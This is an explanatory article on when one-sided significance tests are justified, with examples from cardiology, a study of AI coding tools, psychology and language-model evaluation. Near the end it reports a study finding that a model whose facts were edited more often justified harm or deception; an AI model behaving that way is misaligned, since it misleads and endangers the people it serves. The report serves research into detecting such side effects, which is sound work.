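The *New England Journal of Medicine* asks for two-sided p-values unless the design requires a one-sided test, as in trials meant to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. *Nature* and its sister journals require authors to state on a reporting form whether each test was one-sided or two-sided, so readers can convert between the two by doubling or halving the p-value. In 1962 Arthur Melton, who had edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, described a strong reluctance to publish main findings that were significant only at the 5% level, whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. Hurlbert and Lombardi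 think such policies tempted researchers to use one-sided tests. They would abolish fixed significance thresholds, which would remove the incentive to switch to a one-sided test to turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04.

### The premise that a treatment can only help

Some researchers defend a one-sided test by saying that the opposite result cannot happen, but they can be wrong. Indrayan (2007), in *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research*, uses iron supplements as an example of a treatment that can do no harm. That may be true of a patient's iron levels, but not of their health in general. In 2006 Sunil Sazawal and colleagues reported a trial in Zanzibar, where malaria was common, that gave young children iron and folic acid or a placebo. The children who received iron were 12% more likely to die or to need hospital treatment for a serious illness, with a 95% interval from 2% to 23%.

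A researcher has to consider every outcome that matters to the decision, including those the treatment doesn't target, before ruling out the opposite result. Two larger surprises, one in cardiology and one in software development, show how confident experts can be about the direction of an effect and still be wrong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives, and doctors were already prescribing them. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987 to test this. The investigators first gave heart-attack survivors one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats the drug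 had suppressed to either the drug or a placebo. These patients seemed most likely to benefit.

The original plan was a one-sided 5% test for benefit. The trial's data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews results during a trial, changed the plan before its first review of the data. It lowered the level for benefit to 2.5% and added a 2.5% boundary for harm, which made the plan equivalent to a two-sided 5% test.

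In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on the drugs than on placebo. The first report covered an average of ten months, in which 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The totals were slightly higher in the final report on these two drugs, published in 1991.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
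|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. A simple comparison of the totals, ignoring the repeated interim reviews, gives a z of about 4 in the direction of harm and a two-sided p-value of about 0.00007. The one-sided p-value for benefit is 0.99996. A strictly one-sided test would therefore have shown only that the drugs did not significantly reduce deaths, the same conclusion as if 45 patients had died in each group.

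The monitoring board would hardly have ignored 63 deaths against 26, even if the plan had set no boundary for harm. But it would then have had to decide during the trial how many extra deaths were too many. Because it had set the boundary beforehand, nobody could object that it had made up the rule to fit the results.

The trial also fails Bland and Altman's condition about action. If the drugs had made no difference to survival, doctors might have kept prescribing them to relieve symptoms. Once it was clear that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, doctors had to stop giving them to patients like those in the trial.

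### METR's study of experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in July 2025 of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

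METR also asked the developers and outside experts to predict the effect.

| Source | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the study | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although everyone had expected a speed-up and the developers still believed, after finishing, that AI had sped them up. If the estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a z of about 2.2 towards a slowdown and a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. This evidence is much weaker than in the arrhythmia trial, but it meets the usual threshold.

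A one-sided test for a speed-up would have given a p-value of about 0.99, and METR would have reported no significant speed-up. Because the study had only 16 developers, many readers would probably have concluded that it was too small to detect the expected benefit. The matching one-sided 95% limit would still have allowed for a speed-up, because it rules out only slowdowns of more than about 35%. The two-sided 95% interval rules out any average speed-up on these tasks, so it contradicts the forecasts.

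The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported results from a larger experiment started in August 2025. Developers from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed tasks on which AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Neither result would have been significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for a speed-up, since the intervals imply one-sided p-values of roughly 0.08 for the returning developers and 0.26 for the new ones.

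### The same decision and the same report

The METR study shows why a condition based only on action is too weak. A company deciding whether to buy AI coding tools might decline them whether they make no difference or slow developers down, so by Bland and Altman's standard it could use a one-sided test. But a company whose developers already use the tools would treat the two results differently, and so would a researcher forecasting how fast AI will speed up software development. Both can do this only if the study reports the slowdown.

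A one-sided test is justified when a result in the opposite direction would lead to the same decision and report as finding no difference. Whether that is the case can depend as much on the study's purpose as on its subject.

| Study | If there is no difference | If the result is in the opposite direction | Does a one-sided test fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lecturer tests quizzes for one course and tells nobody | Does not add quizzes | Does not add quizzes | Yes |
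| The lecturer publishes the result | Reports no clear benefit | Warns lecturers who already use quizzes | No |
| A trial tests a heart drug already in use | Doctors may keep it for symptoms | Doctors stop prescribing it | No |
| A developer tests whether a new model version is safer | Reports no clear safety gain | Looks for the cause and reports a worsening | No |

The developer in the last row might keep the old version in both cases, so a one-sided test would be enough for that decision. The developer would still need a two-sided test for its report, because a worsening suggests that something in the new version's training made it less safe, and outside auditors would want to know. If the developer has already released the new version, the two cases also differ for the decision, since a worsening might be a reason to withdraw it.

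Analysts can apply the criterion before they collect data by writing down the sentence they would publish if they found no difference and the one they would publish if they found a large effect in the opposite direction. If the two sentences differ, analysts should use a two-sided test.

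## How much does choosing the direction after seeing the data inflate significance?

An analyst who sees the result and then runs a one-sided test in the direction of the observed difference doubles the test's false-positive rate. At a nominal 5%, the true rate is 10%. Other ways of switching between tests raise the rate from 5% to 7.5%. These figures follow from simple arithmetic, but how often researchers choose the direction late is much harder to find out, because papers usually report only the final test.

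### Why the rate doubles

Every comparison has two one-sided p-values, one for improvement and one for worsening. If z is 1.8, they are 0.036 and 0.964. They add up to 1 because they are the areas under the bell curve above and below 1.8. An analyst who picks the direction after seeing the data always reports the smaller one.

Suppose that two versions of a model are equally safe. The p-value for improvement is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is at or below α with probability α. The p-value for worsening is at or below α whenever the p-value for improvement is at or above 1 − α, which also has probability α. Both cannot happen at once if α is below one half, so the probabilities add:

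P(smaller p-value ≤ α) = α + α = 2α

Choosing the direction after seeing the data turns a 5% test into a 10% test and a 1% test into a 2% test. The analyst can correct for this by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value, which gives the ordinary two-sided p-value. Because there are only two directions, choosing between them can at most double the false positive rate, whereas choosing the best of many outcomes can inflate it far more.

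In the 500-prompt comparison, an evaluator who decided to test for improvement only after seeing the counts should report a p-value of 0.081, not 0.040, because they would have tested for worsening if the counts had been reversed. An evaluator who committed beforehand to testing for improvement could correctly report 0.040 from the same data. A reader can't tell from the counts which p-value is correct, because that depends on what the evaluator would have done with other results.

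### Switching between tests

Researchers can also switch tests when the result disappoints or surprises them. The table lists the false-positive rates of five procedures. A positive z means the result is in the predicted direction.

| Procedure | Rejects the null hypothesis if z is | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5%, direction fixed beforehand | above 1.645 | 5% |
| One-sided 5%, direction taken from the data | above 1.645 or below −1.645 | 10% |
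| Two-sided 5%, then one-sided 5% in the predicted direction if that misses | above 1.645 or below −1.96 | 7.5% |
| One-sided 5% as predicted, then two-sided 5% if the result is a surprise | above 1.645 or below −1.96 | 7.5% |
| One-sided 2.5%, direction taken from the data | above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 5% |

The two procedures with a false-positive rate of 7.5% claim an effect for the same values of z, whichever test comes first. One researcher starts with a two-sided test and switches to a one-sided test after a near miss in the predicted direction. The other starts with the one-sided test but also reports a large effect in the opposite direction, which seems responsible. Both claim the predicted effect whenever z is above 1.645, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true effect, and the opposite effect whenever z is below −1.96, which happens 2.5% of the time.

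The monitoring board of the arrhythmia trial avoided this problem by halving the significance level for benefit when it added a boundary for harm. Adding the boundary alone would have raised the total to 7.5%.

Bell (2016), in *Tales of significance*, gives an example where the false positive rate is 10%. Researchers treat female flies with a drug to test whether it changes the proportion of male offspring in either direction. The two-tailed test is not significant. They then run a one-tailed test for an increase in males, because that is what they observed, and get a p-value below 0.05. Since they had predicted neither direction, they would presumably have tested for a decrease if they had seen one. If they had predicted more males from the start, switching from the two-tailed to the one-tailed test would have produced a false positive rate of 7.5%.

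At the halved level that drug regulators prefer, an analyst can take the direction from the data without exceeding 5% in total.

### Ten measures instead of one

A developer comparing two versions of a model will seldom stop at one measure. It might test ten kinds of harmful request separately, and each test is another chance of a false finding. If the tests are independent, no true differences exist and each test has a false-positive rate of r, the chance of at least one false finding in k tests is

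1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Number of measures | Direction fixed beforehand (r = 5%) | Switching after a miss or a surprise (r = 7.5%) | Direction taken from the data (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 54% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 88% |

With ten measures, choosing each test's direction after seeing the data raises the chance of at least one false finding from 40% to 65%. The chance is almost the same when testing 20 measures with the directions fixed in advance, because choosing between two directions amounts to running two tests on each measure.

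The same 65% can arise even when nobody chooses a direction after seeing the data. Suppose the developer tests all ten measures for improvement, an outside auditor tests the same data for worsening, and both chose their directions in advance. Each has a 40% chance of reporting at least one false finding, and someone who reads both reports has a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

Real safety measures are rarely independent. A model that refuses more requests for weapons advice may also refuse more requests for malware, so false findings tend to occur together and the chance of at least one is lower than in the table. This doesn't change the average number of false findings, which for ten measures is 0.5 with fixed directions and 1 with directions chosen from the data.

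The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, doesn't remove the doubling. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at the 5% level each of ten measures must reach 0.5%. If the measures are independent, the chance of any false finding is 4.9% when the directions are fixed in advance and 9.6% when they are chosen from the data. To correct for both the number of tests and the choice of direction, the analyst has to divide by 20.

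Many researchers make no correction for multiple tests. Böschen (2023), in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, used software to read 57,909 articles from 12 journals. The median article with p-values in its text contained 13 p-values per study, but only 24% of articles mentioned a correction.

### How often researchers choose late

The most direct evidence comes from *The Search for Significance*, in which Michał Krawczyk collected more than 135,000 p-values published in five experimental psychology journals between 1996 and early 2008. When an article gave both the test statistic and the p-value for a t-test, a common test of differences between averages, Krawczyk could recalculate the p-value and see whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. This was possible for 1,376 tests, of which 35.8% were one-sided.

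If researchers choose the test that gives them significance, one-sided tests should be most common among results that reach a conventional threshold only with a one-sided test. Krawczyk predicted three ranges where this would happen and found that one-sided tests were the majority across most of each range.

| Threshold | Range where only the one-sided test reaches it (one-sided p) | Where most tests were one-sided |
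|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| 1% | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.045 |

Elsewhere most tests were two-sided. Researchers who choose the number of sides before collecting data don't know where the p-value will fall. Their choice might still be related to it, since people with a firm prediction may study larger effects, but that would make the share of one-sided tests change gradually with the p-value rather than peak just inside each of three thresholds.

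Publication bias could produce such peaks without anyone switching tests. Suppose one team chooses a one-sided test before seeing its data, another chooses a two-sided test, also in advance, and both get a z of 1.88. The first team has a p-value of 0.03 and publishes. The second has a p-value of 0.06, and its paper may never appear. Journals would then contain too many one-sided tests with z-values near 1.88.

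Krawczyk doubts that this explains much of the pattern, because the articles with statistics contained about 30 p-values on average, and a single one would seldom decide whether a journal accepted the paper. That argument is weaker for the p-value of a paper's main hypothesis. The peaks at 1% and 0.1% are a better reason for doubt, because a paper with a two-sided p-value of 0.014 has already passed the 5% threshold, and few editors would reject it for missing 1%.

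But the selection of cases could have exaggerated those lower peaks. Only about one p-value in six was exact, and the rest were inequalities such as "p < 0.01". An inequality shows whether a test was one-sided or two-sided only if exactly one of the two possible p-values satisfies it. If the one-sided p-value is 0.004, the two-sided one is 0.008, so "p < 0.01" fits both tests. If the one-sided p-value is 0.007, the two-sided one is 0.014, so "p < 0.01" can only come from a one-sided test. One-sided tests are therefore easiest to recognise in the ranges where Krawczyk found most of them.

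This problem is smaller near 5%, because authors usually gave exact values for results that just missed significance, so the two-sided tests there can be recognised too. Publication bias is therefore most plausible at the 5% threshold, and case selection is most plausible at the lower thresholds. Together they might explain much of the pattern. Choosing the direction late remains a natural explanation, and Krawczyk cites similar evidence from political science, but we can't tell from the 1,376 cases how common it is.

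They don't show dishonesty either. Krawczyk suggests that a researcher who tries two reasonable analyses and gets p-values of 0.048 and 0.065 may sincerely conclude that the first analysis was right all along.

Böschen's figures for one-sided tests are much lower. The software found one-sided tests in 5% of articles published up to 2015 and 3% of those published later. The gap is mostly because the two studies counted different things. In 86% of the articles, Böschen's software found no statement of whether tests were one-sided or two-sided. Among the articles that did state it, roughly a quarter reported a one-sided test, which is much closer to Krawczyk's 35.8%. For most articles, readers have to assume that an unlabelled test is two-sided or recalculate the p-value themselves.

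Hurlbert and Lombardi's survey of two biology journals suggests that many researchers chose one-sided tests for poor reasons. It doesn't establish whether they did so before or after seeing the data, since a researcher can choose an unjustified test before collecting any.

Even if researchers fairly often switch to a one-sided test after seeing the data, the effect on the overall false-positive rate is modest. Suppose that every researcher plans a two-sided test, and that one in five would switch to a one-sided test in the predicted direction if the result were not significant. The average false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 5.5%. The switched results that became significant would all have one-sided p-values between 0.025 and 0.05, so readers have most reason to ask when the test was chosen if a one-sided p-value falls in that range.

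### The dispute over Bem's one-tailed tests

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Eight of them had statistically significant main effects. In Experiment 9, participants saw 48 words and typed as many as they could remember. A computer then randomly picked half of the words for them to practise. Bem found that they had recalled more of the words they later practised than of the others.

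Bem used one-tailed tests throughout, which critics said could inflate the false-positive rate. Bem and colleagues replied that the ninth experiment, for instance, repeated a significant effect from the eighth, so they had good reason to expect its direction. Ritchie, Wiseman and French pointed out in *Failing the Future* (2012) that Bem had also used one-tailed tests in the eighth experiment, before anyone had replicated the effect.

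None of this proves that Bem chose a direction after seeing the data. It is natural to predict that practice helps memory, even practice that hasn't happened yet. But if participants had reliably recalled fewer of the words they would later practise, that would have been just as hard to explain without some influence from the future. Without a dated record of the plan, critics could not rule out that Bem would have counted that result as a discovery too.

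Ritchie and colleagues avoided that doubt by registering their three replications in advance, with 50 participants in each. Like Bem, they used one-tailed tests. The combined p-value was 0.83, so they found no evidence for the effect.

Ritchie and colleagues also looked separately at participants who described themselves as easily bored, a group in which Bem had often found stronger effects. In one replication, the 16 people in this group recalled fewer of the words they would later practise (t = −2.57). The one-tailed p-value was 0.99. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledged that a two-tailed test would have made the result significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. They dismissed it as almost certainly spurious because they had run many tests and it contradicted Bem's prediction.

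If the researchers had planned a one-tailed test but switched to a two-tailed one when the result went the other way, they could have reported that bored people have a kind of reverse precognition. Their registered plan ruled out this procedure, which has a 7.5% error rate. Böschen also recommends preregistration to settle doubts about when researchers chose the number of sides. A search of titles and abstracts for registered studies and reports found only 82 among the 57,909 articles. The search would miss plans mentioned only in the body of an article, but the practice was clearly rare.

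### The paired bootstrap in language research

The paired bootstrap, a common significance test in research on language technology, can take its direction from the data as part of its normal procedure. Researchers use it when a system's score is not a simple average over sentences, so the usual standard error formula doesn't apply. One such score is BLEU, which is based on how many word sequences a system's translation shares with a human one.

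*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) set out the method. Two systems translate the same 300 sentences, and one scores higher. The researcher draws 300 of these sentences at random, allowing repeats, and compares the systems' scores on the new set. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often each system scores higher. If either system led in at least 95% of the resampled sets, Koehn called that system better "with 95% statistical significance".

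Either system can win under this rule. If the scores are roughly normal, a system leads in 95% of resamples when its observed lead is 1.645 standard errors. Two equally good systems will differ by at least that much, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. The 95% rule is therefore a one-sided 5% test with the direction taken from the data, which is the same as a two-sided 10% test. For single systems, Koehn calculated an ordinary 95% interval by dropping the top and bottom 2.5% of the resampled scores. The matching rule for a comparison would require a lead in 97.5% of resamples.

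In the 500-prompt comparison, the new version would lead in about 97% of resamples. That satisfies Koehn's rule, even though the two-sided p-value from the normal approximation is 0.058.

Koehn checked the method and concluded that it was, if anything, cautious. He compared nine pairs of translation systems, treating their scores on 30,000 sentences as their true quality. In 394 cases, the leading system won between 95% and 97.9% of resamples, and it was the better system in 98% of those cases. But every pair differed in quality by 0.5 to 5.1 BLEU points, so the check could not measure how often the method wrongly finds a difference between two equal systems.

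The two closest systems, which translated from Portuguese and Danish, differed by only 0.5 points. On test sets of 100 sentences, the method classified the Portuguese system as better 7% of the time and the Danish system as better 2% of the time. The 9% total is about what one would expect from a 10% test on nearly equal systems, and more than a fifth of those classifications were wrong.

*An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) used a version of the bootstrap that produces a p-value. The resampled differences cluster around the observed lead, but would cluster around zero if the systems were equal, so a resample counts as extreme only if its lead is more than twice the observed one. When the resampled differences are symmetric, this gives the same p-value as taking the share of resamples in which the leader falls behind.

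According to reading notes from ÚFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, the test orders the systems in each pair so that the observed lead is always positive. The null hypothesis is that the leading system is no better than the other, so the p-value is one-sided, and its direction depends on which system leads in the data.

If researchers compare a new system with an established baseline and would only ever claim that the new one is better, they fixed the direction before the test and the one-sided p-value is correct. If they would report whichever system won, the one-sided p-value is half what it should be, which inflates significance.

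*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) compares ways to choose questions for personality questionnaires, and the observed winner set the direction of each test. The researchers report only that they first selected the comparisons in which one method had outperformed another, then calculated Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' one-sided p-value for each. Unless they had predicted every winner, a reported 0.03 should be 0.06. *Phonology-Guided Speech-to-Speech Translation for African Languages* (2024) applies a 95% threshold to three ways of scoring translations but labels it one-tailed, so readers can convert it to a two-sided one.

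The inflation grows when researchers pick the winner from more than two candidates. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which compares automatic measures of translation quality, takes the measure that performed best on the data and treats another as equally good if the leader beats it in fewer than 95% of 10,000 resamples. With three equally good candidates and independent errors of the same size, the leader would appear significantly better than at least one of the others about 23% of the time.

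A one-sided 5% test can have a 10% false positive rate even when the direction is fixed in advance, if researchers run it only when the results favor that direction. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) describes this as normal in search engine research, where researchers compare the average scores first and run a significance test if the new system is ahead. Suppose that 100 new systems are no better than their baselines. About 50 will be ahead by chance, and one-sided 5% tests will find about five of those significant, which is 5% of all the systems but 10% of the tests run. With two-sided tests, the figures would be 2.5% and 5%.

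Using a bootstrap test can inflate the false-positive rate slightly further. Urbano and colleagues simulated search systems with equal true scores and found that, with 50 queries, a one-sided bootstrap test at the 5% level had a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Choosing the direction after seeing the data would raise that to almost 11%. The t-test's rate stayed at 5%, and Urbano and colleagues recommended the t-test over the bootstrap for comparing average scores.

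Confusion between one-sided and two-sided tests has also distorted the field's view of its methods. In 2005 Stefan Riezler and John Maxwell compared the bootstrap with approximate randomization, a test that repeatedly swaps outputs at random between the two systems being compared. The bootstrap gave lower p-values, and later papers often cited this as evidence that the bootstrap makes results look significant too easily.

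Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found a simpler explanation in the published algorithm. The algorithm took absolute values in a way that left out every resample below the average, so the bootstrap was in effect one-sided, while the randomization test was two-sided. After they doubled the bootstrap's p-values, the two methods' p-values were extremely close, and the bootstrap's were marginally higher in two of the five comparisons. They could not tell whether Riezler and Maxwell had run the algorithm as printed. In Graham, Mathur and Baldwin's own experiments on translation systems, the two methods gave almost identical results.

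An evaluator can check an unfamiliar bootstrap program in the same way, using a measure that is a simple average over prompts. If the program's p-value is about half that of a two-sided paired t-test on the same data, the program is running a one-sided test. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) cites a survey of 769 machine translation papers from about ten years, in which fewer than 30% of the recent papers included a significance test.

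## Is there a valid way to let the data choose the direction?

Analysts can let the data choose the direction if they halve the significance level, but they lose the extra power of a one-sided test. Some statisticians argue that the halving is unnecessary, because two treatments are never exactly equal. Others keep the error rate near 5% by testing the direction on fresh data, or by dividing the 5% unevenly between the two directions beforehand. Bayesian statisticians instead calculate the probability that the observed direction is wrong.

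### "Higher", "lower" or "undecided"

Strictly, a significant two-sided test leaves the direction open. In 1960, the psychologist Henry Kaiser called this "a sterile way to do business" and proposed two one-sided tests instead, one in each direction, at 2.5% each. The researcher then concludes "higher", "lower" or "undecided". *Controlling Type III Errors* calls this a three-choice test. *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017) says that most researchers already work this way, sometimes without realising it.

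With three choices, a researcher can make a directional error (also called a type III error), which means concluding that an effect has one sign when it has the other. Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, based their argument on this error and held that the true difference between two treatments is never exactly zero. If so, either "higher" or "lower" is always correct, and only the other conclusion can be a directional error. Each one-sided test can therefore use the full 5% instead of half of it.

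The proof for a normally distributed estimate is short. Let d be the true difference divided by the standard error, so that z varies around d with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher concludes "higher" if z is above 1.645 and "lower" if it is below −1.645. If d is positive, "lower" is the only wrong conclusion, and its probability is

P(z < −1.645) = Φ(−1.645 − d) < Φ(−1.645) = 5%

where Φ is again the area under the normal curve. If d is negative, the same argument applies to "higher". Only d = 0 remains. In that case both conclusions are wrong and the error rate is 10%, but Jones and Tukey's premise excludes it.

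The researcher gains the power of a one-sided test without having to predict the direction. McDaid and colleagues calculate that when the true difference is 2.5 standard errors, power rises from 70.5% under Kaiser's rule to 80.4% under Jones and Tukey's. The statistician Laurence Freedman argued in 2008 that adopting the rule would end the controversy over one-sided and two-sided tests.

### How many of the claims have the wrong sign

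Jones and Tukey's 5% is a share of all comparisons, including undecided ones. Readers mostly see the comparisons that end in a claim, and the share of these with the wrong sign can be much higher.

| True difference, in standard errors | Right claim | Wrong claim | Share of claims with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 4.1% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
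| 2 | 64% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

In the 500-prompt comparison, half a standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, or three harmful answers. If the new version were truly safer by that much, an evaluator using Jones and Tukey's rule would declare one version safer in 14% of such comparisons, and one in nine of those declarations would be wrong.

Kaiser's stricter threshold hardly reduces the share of claims that get the direction wrong. When the true difference is half a standard error, that share falls only from 11% to 9%, while the chance of a correct claim falls from 12.6% to 7.2%. The share depends much more on how large the true difference is compared with the noise, so the remedy is to collect more data.

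Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, work out when a study is too small for a test to be worthwhile. They assign a loss of 1 to claiming the wrong sign, 0.025 to staying undecided and zero to claiming the right sign. Never deciding therefore always gives a loss of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided 5% test has a higher average loss than that when its power is below about 12%, because more than one in 40 of its claims then has the wrong sign. They call such tests futile. At 80% power, the average loss is only a fifth of the loss from never deciding, which they suggest as a reasonable standard for a worthwhile study.

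### Can the true difference be zero?

Tukey wrote in 1991 that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place", which is plausible for two drugs or two fertilisers. McDaid and colleagues give examples from other fields where a difference of exactly zero is credible. Physicists believe that an electron and its antiparticle have the same mass, and mathematicians can seriously consider whether exactly half the decimal digits of π are odd.

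If an evaluator runs the same model twice on the same prompts with the same settings, as researchers at Amazon have done, the answers may vary at random, but the true difference between the runs is exactly zero. An evaluator who then used two one-sided 5% tests, one in each direction, would call one run safer than the other 10% of the time, and every such claim would be false.

True differences that are almost zero are probably more common than differences of exactly zero. When a company serves the same model on different hardware, small rounding differences can change an occasional answer. The true difference in harmful answers may not be exactly zero, but there is little reason to expect it to be large enough to matter. Jones and Tukey's guarantee still holds, because the probability of a wrong sign stays just below 5%. But the evaluator would report a change in safety in about 10% of comparisons,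 and nearly half of those reports would have the wrong sign.

The premise is safer when a developer has retrained a model, since new training almost certainly changes its behaviour at least slightly. An evaluator who relies on the premise should still say so, because a reader who thinks it plausible that there is no difference will want the stricter threshold.

McDaid and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both kinds of reader. It has five possible conclusions because it distinguishes "higher" from the weaker "at least as high". A z between 1.645 and 1.96 supports only the weaker claim. If the true difference is zero, "at least as high" is correct, so only a z beyond 1.96 in either direction leads to an error, which happens 5% of the time. If the true difference is negative, every z above 1.645 leads to an error, but this happens less than 5% of the time.

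The rule suits the 500-prompt comparison, where z is about 1.9.

| Rule | Assumes the difference is not exactly zero? | Conclusion about the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | No | Undecided |
| Jones and Tukey | Yes | Safer |
| McDaid and colleagues | No | At least as safe |

The evaluator can take the direction from the data at a threshold of 1.645 and still keep the error rate at 5%, provided the report claims only "at least as safe", not "safer". Readers who accept Jones and Tukey's premise can then infer "safer" themselves.

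### Three-sided testing

An evaluator may care more about whether a difference is large enough to matter than whether it is exactly zero. In *Three‐sided hypothesis testing*, Goeman, Solari and Stijnen (2010) developed a method for clinical trials that tests three statements together: that one treatment is worse than another by more than a set margin, that the two differ by no more than that margin, and that the first is better by more than that margin.

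Exactly one of these statements is true, so the researcher can wrongly reject only that one. Each statement can therefore have its own 5% test. The tests of "worse" and "better" are one-sided. The test of "within the margin" must be two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, because the data could contradict it in either direction.

Suppose the evaluator in the 500-prompt comparison had set a margin of 1 percentage point. The estimate is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.26.

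| Statement about the new version | Estimate needed to reject it | Rejected at 2.4? |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe by more than 1 point | Above 1.1 | Yes |
| Within 1 point of the old version | Above 3.5 or below −3.5 | No |
| Safer by more than 1 point | Below −1.1 | No |

The evaluator can conclude that the new version is at most 1 point less safe, but can't tell whether it is meaningfully safer or about the same. If the two versions were equally safe, as when one model is run twice, the chance of wrongly claiming a change of more than 1 point in either direction would be about 0.6%.

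If the margin is zero, the procedure becomes the five-conclusion rule. This explains why Goeman and colleagues could report that a researcher can sometimes infer the sign of an effect without being able to reject an effect of zero. The inferred sign is the weaker kind, "at least as high".

In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain how to read the result from confidence intervals. A change is meaningful if the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the margin, and two options are practically equal if the 90% interval lies within it. In their example, managers disagree about whether telling customers that the medium package is the most popular will raise or lower sales. The company decides in advance to ignore differences below $10,000 a month. It then finds an increase of $18,000 with a standard error of $3,000, which gives a 95% interval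 from about $12,100 to $23,900. The whole interval is above $10,000, so the tactic is worth adopting, even though the managers never agreed on a direction.

This also requires more data. With 500 prompts and a margin of 1 point in either direction, the evaluator could never show that two versions are practically equal, because the 90% interval is about 4 points wide and would have to fit within a 2-point range. That would take more than 2,000 prompts at the same rate of changed results, even if the estimated difference were exactly zero.

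### Finding the direction on separate data

The analyst can also split the data and use one part to choose the direction and the other to run a one-sided test in that direction. If there is no true difference, the direction chosen from the first part is random and gives no information about the second part, so the test has its stated false-positive rate of 5%, not 10%.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues used this approach in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (May 2026) to find out what else changes when a developer modifies a model for a specific purpose. Nobody can specify the direction of a side effect before knowing what the side effect is.

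They gave the original and the modified model the same prompts, grouped by topic, and split each group into two parts. GPT-5 read 20 pairs of answers from the first part and described how the two models differed. This description set the direction, for example that the original model gives more concrete answers than the modified one, which is vague.

A second language model then read the description and an answer to a prompt from the other part, without being told which model had written the answer. It gave the answer a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the description of the original model. Pope and colleagues used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the original model's answers tended to rank above the other model's. If a description had the two models the wrong way round, the original model's answers would tend to rank lower and the description would fail the test.

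The data has to be divided by prompt. TruthfulQA, one of their prompt collections, has only 817 questions, so they collected between 20 and 100 answers to each from both models. If answers to the same question had appeared in both parts, the second part would not have been an independent check.

Because they had up to 135 descriptions to test at once, Pope and colleagues also limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, to 5%. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With 135 tests, the threshold is 0.05/135 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/135 for the next, and so on. Every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding.

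The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs. Persona covers personality, values and opinions, BOLD consists of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Change to the model | Persona (135 descriptions) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
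| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

For the fact-editing result, the direction had to come from the data, because it is hard to imagine anyone registering the right prediction in advance. The edits changed facts such as where an eighteenth-century theatre director had died. Afterwards the model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics, and more often justified harm or deception.

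The Harry Potter result shows that the method makes few claims when there is little to find. If the true differences on 135 measures were close to zero, Jones and Tukey's rule would produce about 14 claims, nearly half of them with the wrong sign. Pope and colleagues made none. The model's personality could still have changed. They tested each description on 400 answers, and by their planning formula, the first finding out of 135 would require an answer from the original model to outscore one from the modified model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

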